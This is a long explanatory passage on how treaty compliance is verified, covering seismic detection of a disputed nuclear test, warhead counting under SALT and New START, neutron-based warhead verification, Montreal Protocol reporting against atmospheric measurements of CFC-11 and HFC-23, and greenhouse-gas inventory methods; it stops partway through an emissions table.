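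The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Eleven days later it reported two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at the time the Americans had given. It said that it can identify events consistent with a nuclear test from about 500 tonnes upward, and that these were far smaller, so it could not tell what had caused them.

Under the Kazakhstan formula, a yield of 500 tonnes, or 0.5 kilotons, has a logarithm of about −0.30 and produces a magnitude of about 4.2. An event of magnitude 2.75 moves the ground only about a twenty-eighth as much. Its magnitude corresponds to a logarithm of about −2.21, or roughly 6 tonnes. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, estimated between 3 and 15 tonnes.

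These figures assume that nobody muffled the explosion. The United States alleges that China did. If so, the true yield was larger, but the magnitude is not enough to calculate by how much. The formula is also based on mostly larger explosions at a different test site. With the Nevada constants, the same magnitude would mean about 50 tonnes, still only a tenth of the CTBTO's threshold.

There is some evidence for an explosion. NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But a small earthquake can look the same when only one good station records it, and the only good station here was in Kazakhstan. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. The location is also uncertain. The CTBTO's two sets of coordinates are about 60 kilometers apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometers from the test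 site. No government has announced detecting radioactive gas.

Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for June 21 to 23 by comparing them with the waveforms of known events nearby. The official bulletin listed one event in the area for those three days, while Kitov's automatic search found 30, including 12 on June 22. Most came at hours that suggest mining or other industrial work. Analysts have not reviewed these detections individually, but with so many of them, a faint signal on the right day is weak evidence by itself.

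The United States may know more than it has published. The official who gave the magnitude declined to say whether there was other intelligence, according to Connecticut Public (2026). PISM notes that members of Congress with access to secret assessments have not disputed them, and takes this as a sign that the intelligence agencies were confident. That is a reason to take the charge seriously, but other governments can't check it. The public evidence is consistent with a small explosion but doesn't establish that a nuclear one took place.

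Even an explosion this small might have some military use. Liang cites the National Research Council's view that tests below 100 tonnes could help with safety checks and with developing some low-yield weapons. On September 30, 2026, the United States used conventional explosives and radioactive tracers in a tunnel in Nevada to get better at detecting muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026).

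Inspectors could look for evidence on the ground only once the treaty is in force, and only if its Executive Council approves a government's request. About 250 experts rehearsed such an inspection in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026, with 150 tonnes of equipment (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026). They searched about 900 square kilometers for sites that the organizers had planted (Hartman, *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, 2026). A square of that area measures 30 kilometers on each side, too small to contain both of the positions that the CTBTO gave for the events of June 2020. Inspectors sent to China would first have needed a better location. They would also have had to arrive within weeks to have much hope of finding short-lived xenon, but the United States made its accusation more than five years after the events.

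Better seismometers may never be enough for the smallest experiments. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to experiments that the treaty allows, to confirm that none produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They could do this without waiting for the treaty to enter into force, but each would have to admit its rivals to one of its most secret sites.

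## Warheads: hidden objects counted through their launchers

Unlike a nuclear test, a warhead in storage produces no signal that another country can pick up. It fits in an ordinary truck, and a bunker roof hides it from satellites. The uranium or plutonium inside gives off some radiation, but this weakens quickly with distance. If a detector 1 meter away registers 1,000 particles a second, the same detector 100 meters away would register about one every ten seconds, too few to stand out from natural radiation. The detector would register about one every three years on a satellite 300 kilometers up, even if the atmosphere let all the particles through.

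Arms treaties have therefore mostly limited the missiles and bombers that deliver warheads. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), negotiators assumed that delivery systems were a reliable proxy for a state's ability to strike, and checking the warheads themselves risked exposing their design. The proxy worked well as long as each missile carried one warhead.

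### Silos, submarines and SALT I

It is hard to build a missile silo in secret. Each American Minuteman silo required a hole about 24 meters deep and 8 meters wide, which left some 1,100 cubic meters of earth on the surface (Morić and Korda, 2025, *Inspections without Inspectors*). Countries tend to build silos in large groups, away from cities and to similar designs, so analysts know what to look for. Within two months in 2021, several teams of private analysts revealed hundreds of new silos in northern China.

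A submarine is hidden at sea, but it is built in one of a few known shipyards and has to return to port, where satellites can photograph it. Satellites can also photograph bombers on airfields. Missiles on trucks are harder to count because they are driven out of their bases and hidden.

By the time of the SALT I agreements in 1972, American satellites could count Soviet silos and submarines well enough for a treaty without inspectors. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* credits better satellites and other sensors with letting American officials discuss limits that would have been unthinkable ten or twenty years earlier. SALT I was also easier to verify than the freeze the United States proposed in 1964, because it mainly froze the number of launchers. The 1964 proposal would also have covered the characteristics of missiles, and a satellite can't photograph a guidance system.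 In SALT I, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", a phrase that SIPRI traces to the SALT I treaty on missile defenses.

Besides the satellites, the missile balance had changed since 1964, when the United States was far ahead in long-range missiles and a freeze would have locked in its lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers for long-range land-based missiles, against 1,054 American ones. Both governments were also worried about money. President Johnson opened the process in January 1967 with a secret letter to the Soviet premier, quoted in Perkovich's *No Losers*, in which he warned of "colossal costs" on both sides with little gain in security. Observability explains why the two countries limited launchers and did without inspectors, but it explains less well why they agreed in 1972 and not earlier.

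### Several warheads on one missile

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets. Each warhead rides in its own reentry vehicle, a cone that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. The later American Peacekeeper missile carried ten warheads. A country that replaced 100 single-warhead missiles with 100 Peacekeepers would go from 100 warheads to 1,000, but satellite images would still show 100 silos.

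START I, signed in 1991, dealt with this through a counting rule. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this gave an upper limit on the warheads a country could deploy, but not necessarily the actual number. If a missile counted as eight warheads and its owner removed four, it still counted as eight.

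Under New START, the parties counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. They could do this only because the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and then START I had made inspections normal. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads each missile carried. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying code. Russia also gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left its factory, so that American satellites could watch for it.

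Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the host showed them its front section with a cover over the reentry vehicles. According to Morić and Korda, the inspectors counted the "bumps" and compared the total with the list. If the host said that a bump was a decoy, the inspectors could use a radiation detector to confirm that it was not nuclear. Russian inspectors objected to the hard covers on American Trident missiles because they worried that more than eight warheads could fit underneath.

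Checking only ten missiles a year was still good at deterring the violations that mattered most, because large violations were more likely to be caught. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten random checks have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40. If the country overloads only 4 missiles, the chance falls to about 10 percent, but the country also gains less from cheating.

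The count was least accurate for bombers. Both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the bombers to count. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry a maximum of 16 to 20. The table shows an invented country exactly at the treaty limit of 1,550.

| | Counted under New START | Actually loaded on an ordinary day | Loaded if every bomber is full |
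|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,490 | 1,490 | 1,490 |
| 60 bombers | 60 | 0 | 960 to 1,200 |
| Total | 1,550 | 1,490 | 2,450 to 2,690 |

The official count is 60 too high on most days and could be around 1,000 too low in a crisis, without any violation. The second figure assumes there are enough weapons to fill every bomber, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States has only up to 800 available for them.

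Neither START I nor New START limited warheads in storage. Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports the federation's estimates that Russia has about 4,300 warheads in total and the United States about 3,700. Each total is more than twice what New START allowed either country to deploy. Still, counting warheads through their launchers did not prevent deep cuts. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative partly credits the treaties.

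### After New START

New START expired on February 5, 2026, ending its limits of 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Much of the monitoring had already stopped. Inspections stopped when the COVID-19 pandemic began and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States then stopped sending its own. The expiry also ended each side's promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and sensors, a promise that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* lists as a source of confidence between the two countries. The two governments still notify each other of missile launches under a separate agreement from 1988.

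*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia has said it will keep to the old limits for as long as the United States does. Each side can largely check this for launchers. In January 2025, almost two years after the suspension, the State Department reported with high confidence that Russia had made no large-scale move above the limits. It was much vaguer about warheads, saying that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times.

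That uncertainty matters more now because both countries could add warheads without building new launchers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could double the warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to 800 and realistically add 400 to 500 on submarines. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Loading the submarines would take many months because each has to come into port, but crews could load bombers within days or weeks.

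Satellites might detect some of this work. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes around 12 hours and needs cranes and heavy vehicles. A country could pass off loading missiles or extra warheads as maintenance, but Morić and Korda expect analysts to notice an abnormal amount of such activity over time rather than any one case.

Morić and Korda propose that each country open a silo chosen by the other side, or uncover a missile's reentry vehicles, while the other's satellite passes overhead. The images would need a very high resolution. In commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the bumps in a submarine's open tubes were missiles or water seals. A picture that President Trump tweeted in 2019 revealed that American military satellites have a resolution of about 10 centimeters. Even those satellites could not distinguish a nuclear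 warhead from a decoy, so the method would give only the maximum number of warheads.

In December 2026 the Arms Control Association called on the five main nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and to promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could check much of the freeze, but verifying the promise about warheads would require either this kind of cooperation or inspectors.

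### Proving that an object is a warhead

If a treaty limited stored warheads or required states to destroy them, a state could present inspectors with a fake in a sealed container and keep the real warhead. Inspectors couldn't open the container to check, because the warhead's design is among the state's most closely guarded secrets and could help another country build better weapons. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

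Inspectors could measure a few agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether there is more than a certain mass of it. A crude fake with enough plutonium would pass, although the host would then have to give up the plutonium. Inspectors could instead compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. They could get one by taking a warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to keep fakes on its working missiles.

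Both approaches need detailed measurements that inspectors must not see. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurements, analyzes them internally and displays only "yes" or "no". Both sides have to trust the device, but the host fears that it secretly records data, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to answer "yes". A modern chip has millions of parts too small for X-rays to show, so neither side can rule out a hidden function. Some researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, which are simpler but still run software.

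A zero-knowledge method avoids recording the secret in the first place. The term comes from cryptography, where it means proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a version that compares objects with a beam of neutrons. The detectors are tubes of gel in which passing neutrons create visible bubbles. With ten objects, an inspection would go like this:

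1. The host presents ten objects and declares them identical. One is the template.
2. In private, the host prepares ten sets of tubes by exposing them to neutrons in advance. The parties have agreed that every tube should end up with about 1,200 bubbles. At a spot where a real warhead would let through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles, the host puts in 500 beforehand. At a thicker spot that would let through enough for 400, the host puts in 800.
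3. The inspector chooses the angle and the energy of the beam, and the host brings the ten sets prepared for that choice. The inspector then decides at random which set goes behind which object.
4. The beam passes through each object and adds new bubbles to the ones already in the tubes.
5. Both sides count. Behind a real warhead every tube has about 1,200 bubbles, exactly as if nothing had been in the way.

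The inspector learns that the objects match but learns nothing about their shape. The random scatter reveals nothing either, because it is also the same in every tube, about 35 bubbles (the square root of 1,200). If a fake let through enough neutrons for 800 bubbles where a real warhead allows 700, that tube would have about 1,300 bubbles, exceeding the expected 1,200 by nearly three times the normal scatter.

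A dishonest host could prepare tubes to match fake warheads, so the inspector assigns the tubes at random. If nine of the ten objects are fakes and the host has made nine matching sets of tubes, the trick works only if the one honest set ends up behind the template, a one in ten chance. Allowing for a 10 percent chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, Philippe and colleagues put the host's overall chance of success at 19 percent at most. A second round with new tubes would cut it to less than 4 percent. Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves part of an image in the tubes.

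In the experiment, small patterns of aluminum and steel cubes stood in for warheads. The matching pattern passed, and three altered patterns failed by margins too large to be plausibly due to chance. A fourth altered pattern, with one aluminum cube in place of a steel one, gave a less conclusive result. A genuine object would produce a result that extreme about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would want to repeat the measurement before accusing anyone. The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one beam energy.

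Steel cubes can't show whether the method would detect a swap of one kind of uranium for another. Every isotope (a variety of an element with a particular atomic weight) absorbs neutrons especially strongly at certain energies. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) showed in simulations that this absorption could expose fakes without revealing the weapon's shape or composition. Kowitt and colleagues have now built equipment on the same principle and tested it on real uranium.

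The neutron source fires in short pulses. Faster neutrons arrive first, so a neutron's arrival time shows its energy. In this test, uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, most strongly absorbs neutrons that arrive 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse. An electronic circuit counts the arrivals in that window and in a second window where uranium has no such effect. Dividing the first count by the second gives a ratio that falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. Inspectors would see only these counts and the measuring times, first for the template and then for the object under test. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness stays in the beam for both, so inspectors can't work back from the ratio to the warhead's contents.

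The circuit contains no computer chips. It has about 500 parts, each large enough for either side to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the full signal. To guard against tampering, the inspecting side could supply ten copies and let the host destroy eight to check them. If two of the ten were rigged, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that both escaped the check.

In the test, highly enriched uranium stood in for the warhead, and depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-235, stood in for the fake. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference about six times the measurement uncertainty. But this fake was easy to detect, and the result excludes a day when the neutron source was unstable. On that day the uncorrected difference was only about three times the uncertainty. Kowitt and colleagues think measuring both windows at once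 would solve this.

The proposal assumes that the template is genuine and that the parties agree beforehand on the time windows, the measuring time and the statistical test. It also does not settle how the parties would come to trust the neutron source and the detector, which are more complicated than the circuit. The team has not yet tested the equipment on plutonium, realistic warhead shapes or fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

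Even a perfect test applies only to the objects the host presents. A country could present 1,000 genuine warheads, pass every test and keep another 100 in a bunker it never declared. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes encrypted declarations and a system for tracking warheads, to be combined with other forms of monitoring. Tracking would make it harder to move declared warheads in secret, but inspectors would still need another way to find an undeclared bunker.

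## Ozone-depleting chemicals: production and trade statistics, checked against the air

CFCs are easier to detect from a distance than stored warheads because they eventually escape into the air. But they escape from many millions of refrigerators, insulating foams and spray cans, and no government could meter each one. A small number of factories made the chemicals, so the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol limited production and consumption instead of emissions.

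Production is a good proxy for emissions because CFCs have to be made before they can escape. The two differ mainly in timing. A spray can releases its CFCs within months, while a foam panel in a wall can hold them for decades, so a country can comply fully with the protocol and still emit CFCs for a long time.

### How the protocol counts

The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office in Nairobi that administers the protocol, publishes the rules for calculating consumption (production plus imports minus exports). To calculate its production, a country subtracts whatever it destroys by an approved method and whatever it uses entirely as feedstock, a raw material for making another chemical. Recycled chemicals don't count as production because they were already counted when they were new.

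Suppose a country's factories make 60,000 tonnes of CFCs in a year. They convert 8,000 tonnes into other chemicals and destroy 2,000, which leaves a production of 50,000 tonnes. The country also imports 5,000 tonnes and exports 12,000, so its consumption is 50,000 + 5,000 − 12,000 = 43,000 tonnes.

Some of these chemicals do more damage than others, so the protocol weights each by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the harm from one tonne of it relative to one tonne of CFC-11. The potential is 1 for CFC-11, by definition, and 0.8 for CFC-113. If the 43,000 tonnes consist of 30,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 13,000 of CFC-113, the weighted total is 30,000 + (13,000 × 0.8) = 40,400. The limit applies to the weighted total for a whole group of chemicals, so each country can choose which ones to cut first. The original protocol required a 50 percent cut for a group of five CFCs, so a country with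 a baseline of 40,400 would have had to get down to 20,200.

When the exporting country subtracts 12,000 tonnes from its consumption, the importing country has to add the same 12,000 tonnes to its own. Every traded tonne should therefore appear in two governments' reports. If the importer reports only 9,000 tonnes, either somebody has made a mistake or 3,000 tonnes have gone missing.

### Yearly reports and the Implementation Committee

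Under Article 7 of the Montreal Protocol, each government must send the Ozone Secretariat its production, import and export figures within nine months of the end of each year. The first question on the Secretariat's questionnaire is whether the country imported any of the listed chemicals, and a government that answers "no" skips the import form. In earlier instructions, the Secretariat told governments to report full amounts and let its staff subtract feedstock and other exempt uses. Reporting full amounts makes it harder for a government to hide a doubtful deduction in a net figure.

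The protocol has no inspectors like those of the IAEA, so the accuracy of the figures depends on national records. Governments that have no actual data for the baseline year may use their best estimates. A baseline that is too high makes every later limit easier to meet, so the parties ask a country that wants to revise its baseline for supporting evidence.

When a country's report is missing or shows it above its limit, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, which has two members from each of five regions. The committee asks the government for an explanation and recommends a response to the annual meeting of all parties. The usual result is a plan with yearly targets for getting back under the limit. Developing countries can also get money from the protocol's Multilateral Fund, which the parties agreed to fund with $695 million for 2027–2029. The parties can suspend a country's rights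 under the protocol, including its right to trade in the chemicals, but they have mostly preferred to help countries comply.

Countries do report figures that show them breaking the rules. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA, 2025), a campaign group, examined 122 countries' data on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses, and found that 14 had declared consumption above their baselines. The parties had already given one of them, Saint Lucia, extra time before treating it as non-compliant. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) concludes that almost all parties have met their first HFC targets. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because some of EIA's figures were for 2023, a year before the limit took effect for most developing countries.

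The committee deals well with governments that report honestly but miss a target. It is much less likely to catch a factory that the government doesn't know about or chooses not to report.

### Smuggling in the 1990s

Industrialized countries had to stop making and importing new CFCs, with a few exemptions, by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and Russia kept its factories running past its deadline. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. To speed up the phase-out, the United States taxed CFCs at $5.35 a pound in 1995 (about $11.80 a kilogram), so a smuggler who brought in a 20-tonne container avoided about $236,000 in tax.

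Estimates of the worldwide illegal trade in the mid-1990s ranged from 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year, which shows how hard the trade was to observe. In Miami, CFCs were reportedly the most valuable contraband after cocaine.

Much of the illegal trade went through ordinary ports with false papers. Countries could still trade recycled CFCs, so smugglers labeled new ones as recycled. The two are the same molecule, so a customs officer inspecting a cylinder had little chance of telling them apart. Others declared that their cargo was passing through the United States to Latin America, then sold it in the United States.

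In 1997 the parties agreed that every country would have to license its imports and exports of the chemicals. Licences give customs officers a document to check. They also let the exporting government ask the importing one whether it has approved a shipment, so the two can catch a mismatch before the cargo leaves instead of a year later in the statistics. Licensing can't detect chemicals that never cross a border.

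### CFC-11 and the stations downwind

Air measurements provide a check that doesn't depend on reported statistics. Stations far from industry record the average concentration of a gas, and scientists calculate worldwide emissions from how it changes. In round numbers, the atmosphere contains about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight in the stratosphere destroys about 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. If it falls by only 35,000 the next year, emissions must have risen to 65,000, even though the total is still falling.

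Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so emissions should have been shrinking as old products ran out. But Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that after 2012 its concentration in the air fell much more slowly than before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or about a quarter. Changes in high-altitude winds could have produced up to half of the apparent rise, but they couldn't easily explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Nor could they easily explain why high readings of CFC-11 at Mauna Loa in Hawaii had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial pollutants. The most likely explanation was that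 somebody was making CFC-11 again.

To locate the source, scientists needed stations close enough to catch polluted air before it mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in the far south of Japan, both get air from China when the wind is right. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used weather models to trace each burst of CFC-11 back along its path. They found that yearly emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes (±3,000) higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and nobody has established where the rest came from.

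Measurements from the stations could trace the emissions to a province but not to a company. In 2018 investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese firms that made insulating foam or its ingredients. Eighteen companies in ten provinces acknowledged using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. China's government inspected more than 1,000 companies that year, reported that about ten had used CFC-11, and closed illegal production sites. The amounts it reported finding were far too small to explain the thousands of tonnes in the air. A task force of the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel also thought newly made CFC-11 in insulating foam was the likely cause (TEAP, 2019).

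Two studies published in 2021 found that global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, roughly to their level before the rise, and that eastern China's emissions also returned to their earlier level. The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked, although there is still no full public account of who made the gas. The rise was made public about five years after it began, but the extra emissions will probably delay the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

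Similar measurements can also indicate that a country has complied. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, found a lasting fall in Chinese emissions of another major CFC and took it as evidence that the phase-out had succeeded.

### Old products and feedstock

An air sample shows how much of a gas is present but not whether its release broke a rule, because a molecule of CFC-11 from a secret factory is identical to one from a refrigerator bought legally in 1980.

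A country that has stopped all production might still have 100,000 tonnes of a CFC in old foams and appliances. If experts estimate that 3 to 5 percent leaks out each year, they should expect emissions of 3,000 to 5,000 tonnes a year. Secret production that added 1,000 tonnes a year could easily go unnoticed. The first years after production stops are the hardest to check, because the old stock is still large. Air measurements also miss any new CFC that stays inside a foam. If an illegal producer sold 10,000 tonnes to foam makers, the measurements might at first detect only the part that escaped during manufacture, because the rest would leak out over decades.

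Feedstock use is a different problem because it is legal. The parties exempted it because they assumed factories would use up nearly all of the feedstock. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), the parties expected only 0.5 percent to leak and feedstock use to decline. Refindustry, a trade publication, reports the study's finding that feedstock use instead rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. The study also projects a leakage rate of 3.6 percent. At that rate, a million tonnes of feedstock would produce 36,000 tonnes of emissions instead of 5,000.

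If nothing changes, feedstock leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions and the tropics by 6 to 11 years, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. This could happen without any country exceeding its limit, because the production accounts leave out chemicals used as feedstock. As feedstock use has grown, reported production has become a worse proxy for harm to the ozone layer. The leaks also make air measurements harder to interpret, since they give a country another legal explanation for a gas it has promised to stop making.

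### HFC-23, measured and reported

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 brought HFCs under the protocol. They do little harm to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. Like the protocol's earlier rules, the amendment limits production and consumption of most HFCs, but HFC-23 needed a different rule because it is mainly an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a feedstock for plastics. Making 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 produces 1 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23. The amendment requires factories to destroy this HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", and governments to report how much escapes.

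In this case the protocol does regulate emissions, and they come from only about 50 known factories. According to TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), governments reported 1,003 tonnes for 2024, while air measurements showed about 14,000, with an uncertainty of 1,000, even though these emissions should be much easier to count than those from millions of refrigerators. The measured figure comes from the 2026 edition of the protocol's scientific assessment. Its full text is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

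A rough calculation supports the emissions figure derived from air measurements. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. In 2023 the concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion, which required about 12,000 tonnes of emissions. Chemical reactions destroy HFC-23 very slowly, and replacing that loss required about 2,000 tonnes more. The total is about 14,000 tonnes, close to the 14,200 that Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025) calculated with a full model in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*.

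TEAP estimated that all other known industrial sources, such as the manufacture of fluorine-based plastics, add 500 to 2,500 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. Other gases breaking down in the air add less than about 200 tonnes. Around 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained, and TEAP questions whether the governments' reports include every source. HFC-23 traps roughly 14,600 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century, so the unexplained emissions are equivalent to about 146 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

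Measurements from the stations can locate part of the gap. The table compares Montzka and colleagues' estimates for 2023 with the amounts governments reported to the Ozone Secretariat, in tonnes.

| Measured region | Measured emissions | Reported for the whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 902 |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | 0 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | 0.04 |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
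| World | 14,200 ± 700 | 959 |

Eastern China alone accounts for about 40 percent of the gap. North Korea's report agrees with the measurements, which may surprise readers who expect openness and accurate reporting to go together. (It has only one factory, and the uncertainty is as large as the estimate.)

The regions with usable measurements emitted about 6,100 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, or 43 percent of the world total. That leaves about 8,100 tonnes from places the stations cover poorly. Five countries that generate HFC-23 have no recent estimates from air measurements: Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States. Together they accounted for about 7 percent of the HFC-23 that governments reported generating, or roughly 1,700 tonnes. Even if these countries had released all of it, and the other known industrial sources had added their maximum of 2,500 tonnes, nearly half of the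 8,100 tonnes would still be unexplained. The rest could come from parts of China that the Korean station doesn't cover, from factories that generate more than their governments report, or from an unidentified source.

From 1995 to 2014, measured and expected emissions of HFC-23 differed by only about 700 tonnes a year on average. For part of that time, a United Nations carbon-credit program paid factories to destroy HFC-23 and had outsiders verify the destruction. The European Union, the main market for these credits, stopped accepting them in 2013. The difference began growing in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within a few years, just as a few developing countries reported a large increase in destruction. It looks very much as if some of that reported destruction never took place.

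Still, factories must be destroying much of the gas, because Montzka and colleagues calculate that emissions are about half of what they would be if the HCFC-22 factories released everything they generate. The gap has also shrunk somewhat since 2019, while reported destruction has kept rising. Air measurements can't show whether the remaining gap comes from false reporting, faulty equipment or an unknown process, but a meter on each factory's exhaust, checked by outside auditors, probably could.

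More stations would at least narrow down where emissions come from. A station on Jeju can measure Chinese emissions without China's permission, much as a seismometer in Norway could record Soviet nuclear tests, but such a station needs a willing host downwind of the source. In November 2026 the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but couldn't agree on the operating arrangements for host countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged one another to share HFC-23 measurements voluntarily and asked their scientists for more analysis. But they failed to agree on stronger licensing, better data reporting and new measures against illegal trade, and will take these up again in 2027.

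## Greenhouse gases: emissions calculated by the states that emit them

CFCs have no natural source, so every CFC molecule that reaches a monitoring station was made in a factory. Carbon dioxide comes from power stations, cars and boilers, but also from soils, animals and the sea, and hardly any of these sources has a meter. Governments therefore calculate most of their emissions from figures they already collect for other purposes, such as coal sales and cattle numbers.

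### From tonnes of coal to tonnes of carbon dioxide

The calculation multiplies an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations scientific body, publishes default factors for governments that have none of their own. For the hard coal that many power stations burn, the defaults are 25.8 gigajoules of heat per tonne and 94.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule. (The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) lists both.) For a country that burns 100 million tonnes of this coal, the calculation is:

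- 100 million tonnes × 25.8 gigajoules = 2,580 million gigajoules
- 2,580 million gigajoules × 94.6 kilograms = about 244 million tonnes of carbon dioxide

The gas weighs more than the coal because each carbon atom combines with two oxygen atoms from the air. An error of 5 percent in the coal statistics would change the result by 12 million tonnes.

Mistaking one kind of coal for another would cause a larger error. Lignite, a soft brown coal, has default values of 11.9 gigajoules per tonne and 101.0 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so burning 100 million tonnes of it produces only about 120 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A government that counted its lignite as hard coal would report twice its real emissions. Governments can avoid such errors by measuring their own coal or modeling their power stations in detail. *Emissions Trends and Drivers Supplementary Material* (Dhakal,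 Minx and colleagues, 2022) describes these methods as generally more accurate than the defaults, especially for changes over time.

China's figures have had large errors of both kinds. In 2015 its statistics office raised its figures for past coal use after an economic census found gaps in the data from small companies. The New York Times reported that the figures rose by as much as 17 percent for some years, and by about 600 million tonnes for 2012. At the default emission factors for hard coal, the extra coal for 2012 would add almost 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The true correction was smaller, because much Chinese coal contains less carbon than the defaults assume. Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Nature*, used measurements of Chinese coal and found emission factors about 40 percent below the IPCC defaults. They estimated that China had used 10 percent more energy than its official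 statistics showed, but their estimate of its 2013 emissions was still 14 percent lower than those in earlier inventories.

Comparing one inventory with another would probably not have revealed the missing coal. As Dhakal and colleagues explain, every global inventory takes its energy data from one of four databases, and nearly all the data in those come from the same national statistics. One such inventory, the European Union's EDGAR, applies a single method to every country, and its *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026) gives a world total of 54.1 billion tonnes for 2025. If EDGAR's figure for a country matches the government's, the government did the arithmetic in a standard way but may still have left out some of its coal.

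Climate TRACE (2026), a coalition that estimates emissions source by source, relies less on government statistics. For some power stations, it uses satellite images of steam from the cooling towers to estimate how hard the plant is running, then applies an emission factor. Its total for the first half of 2026 was 29.7 billion tonnes. At that rate, the full-year total would be about 10 percent higher than EDGAR's for 2025, though the two may not count exactly the same sources.

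### Why some gases are much more uncertain

The table gives the IPCC's estimates of world emissions in 2019, in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Other gases are converted to the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century. The IPCC considers it 90 percent likely that the true value lies within the range.

| Source | Emissions in 2019 | Range | Range as a share |
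|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry | 38 | ± 3 | 8% |
| Methane | 11 | ± 3.2 | 29% |
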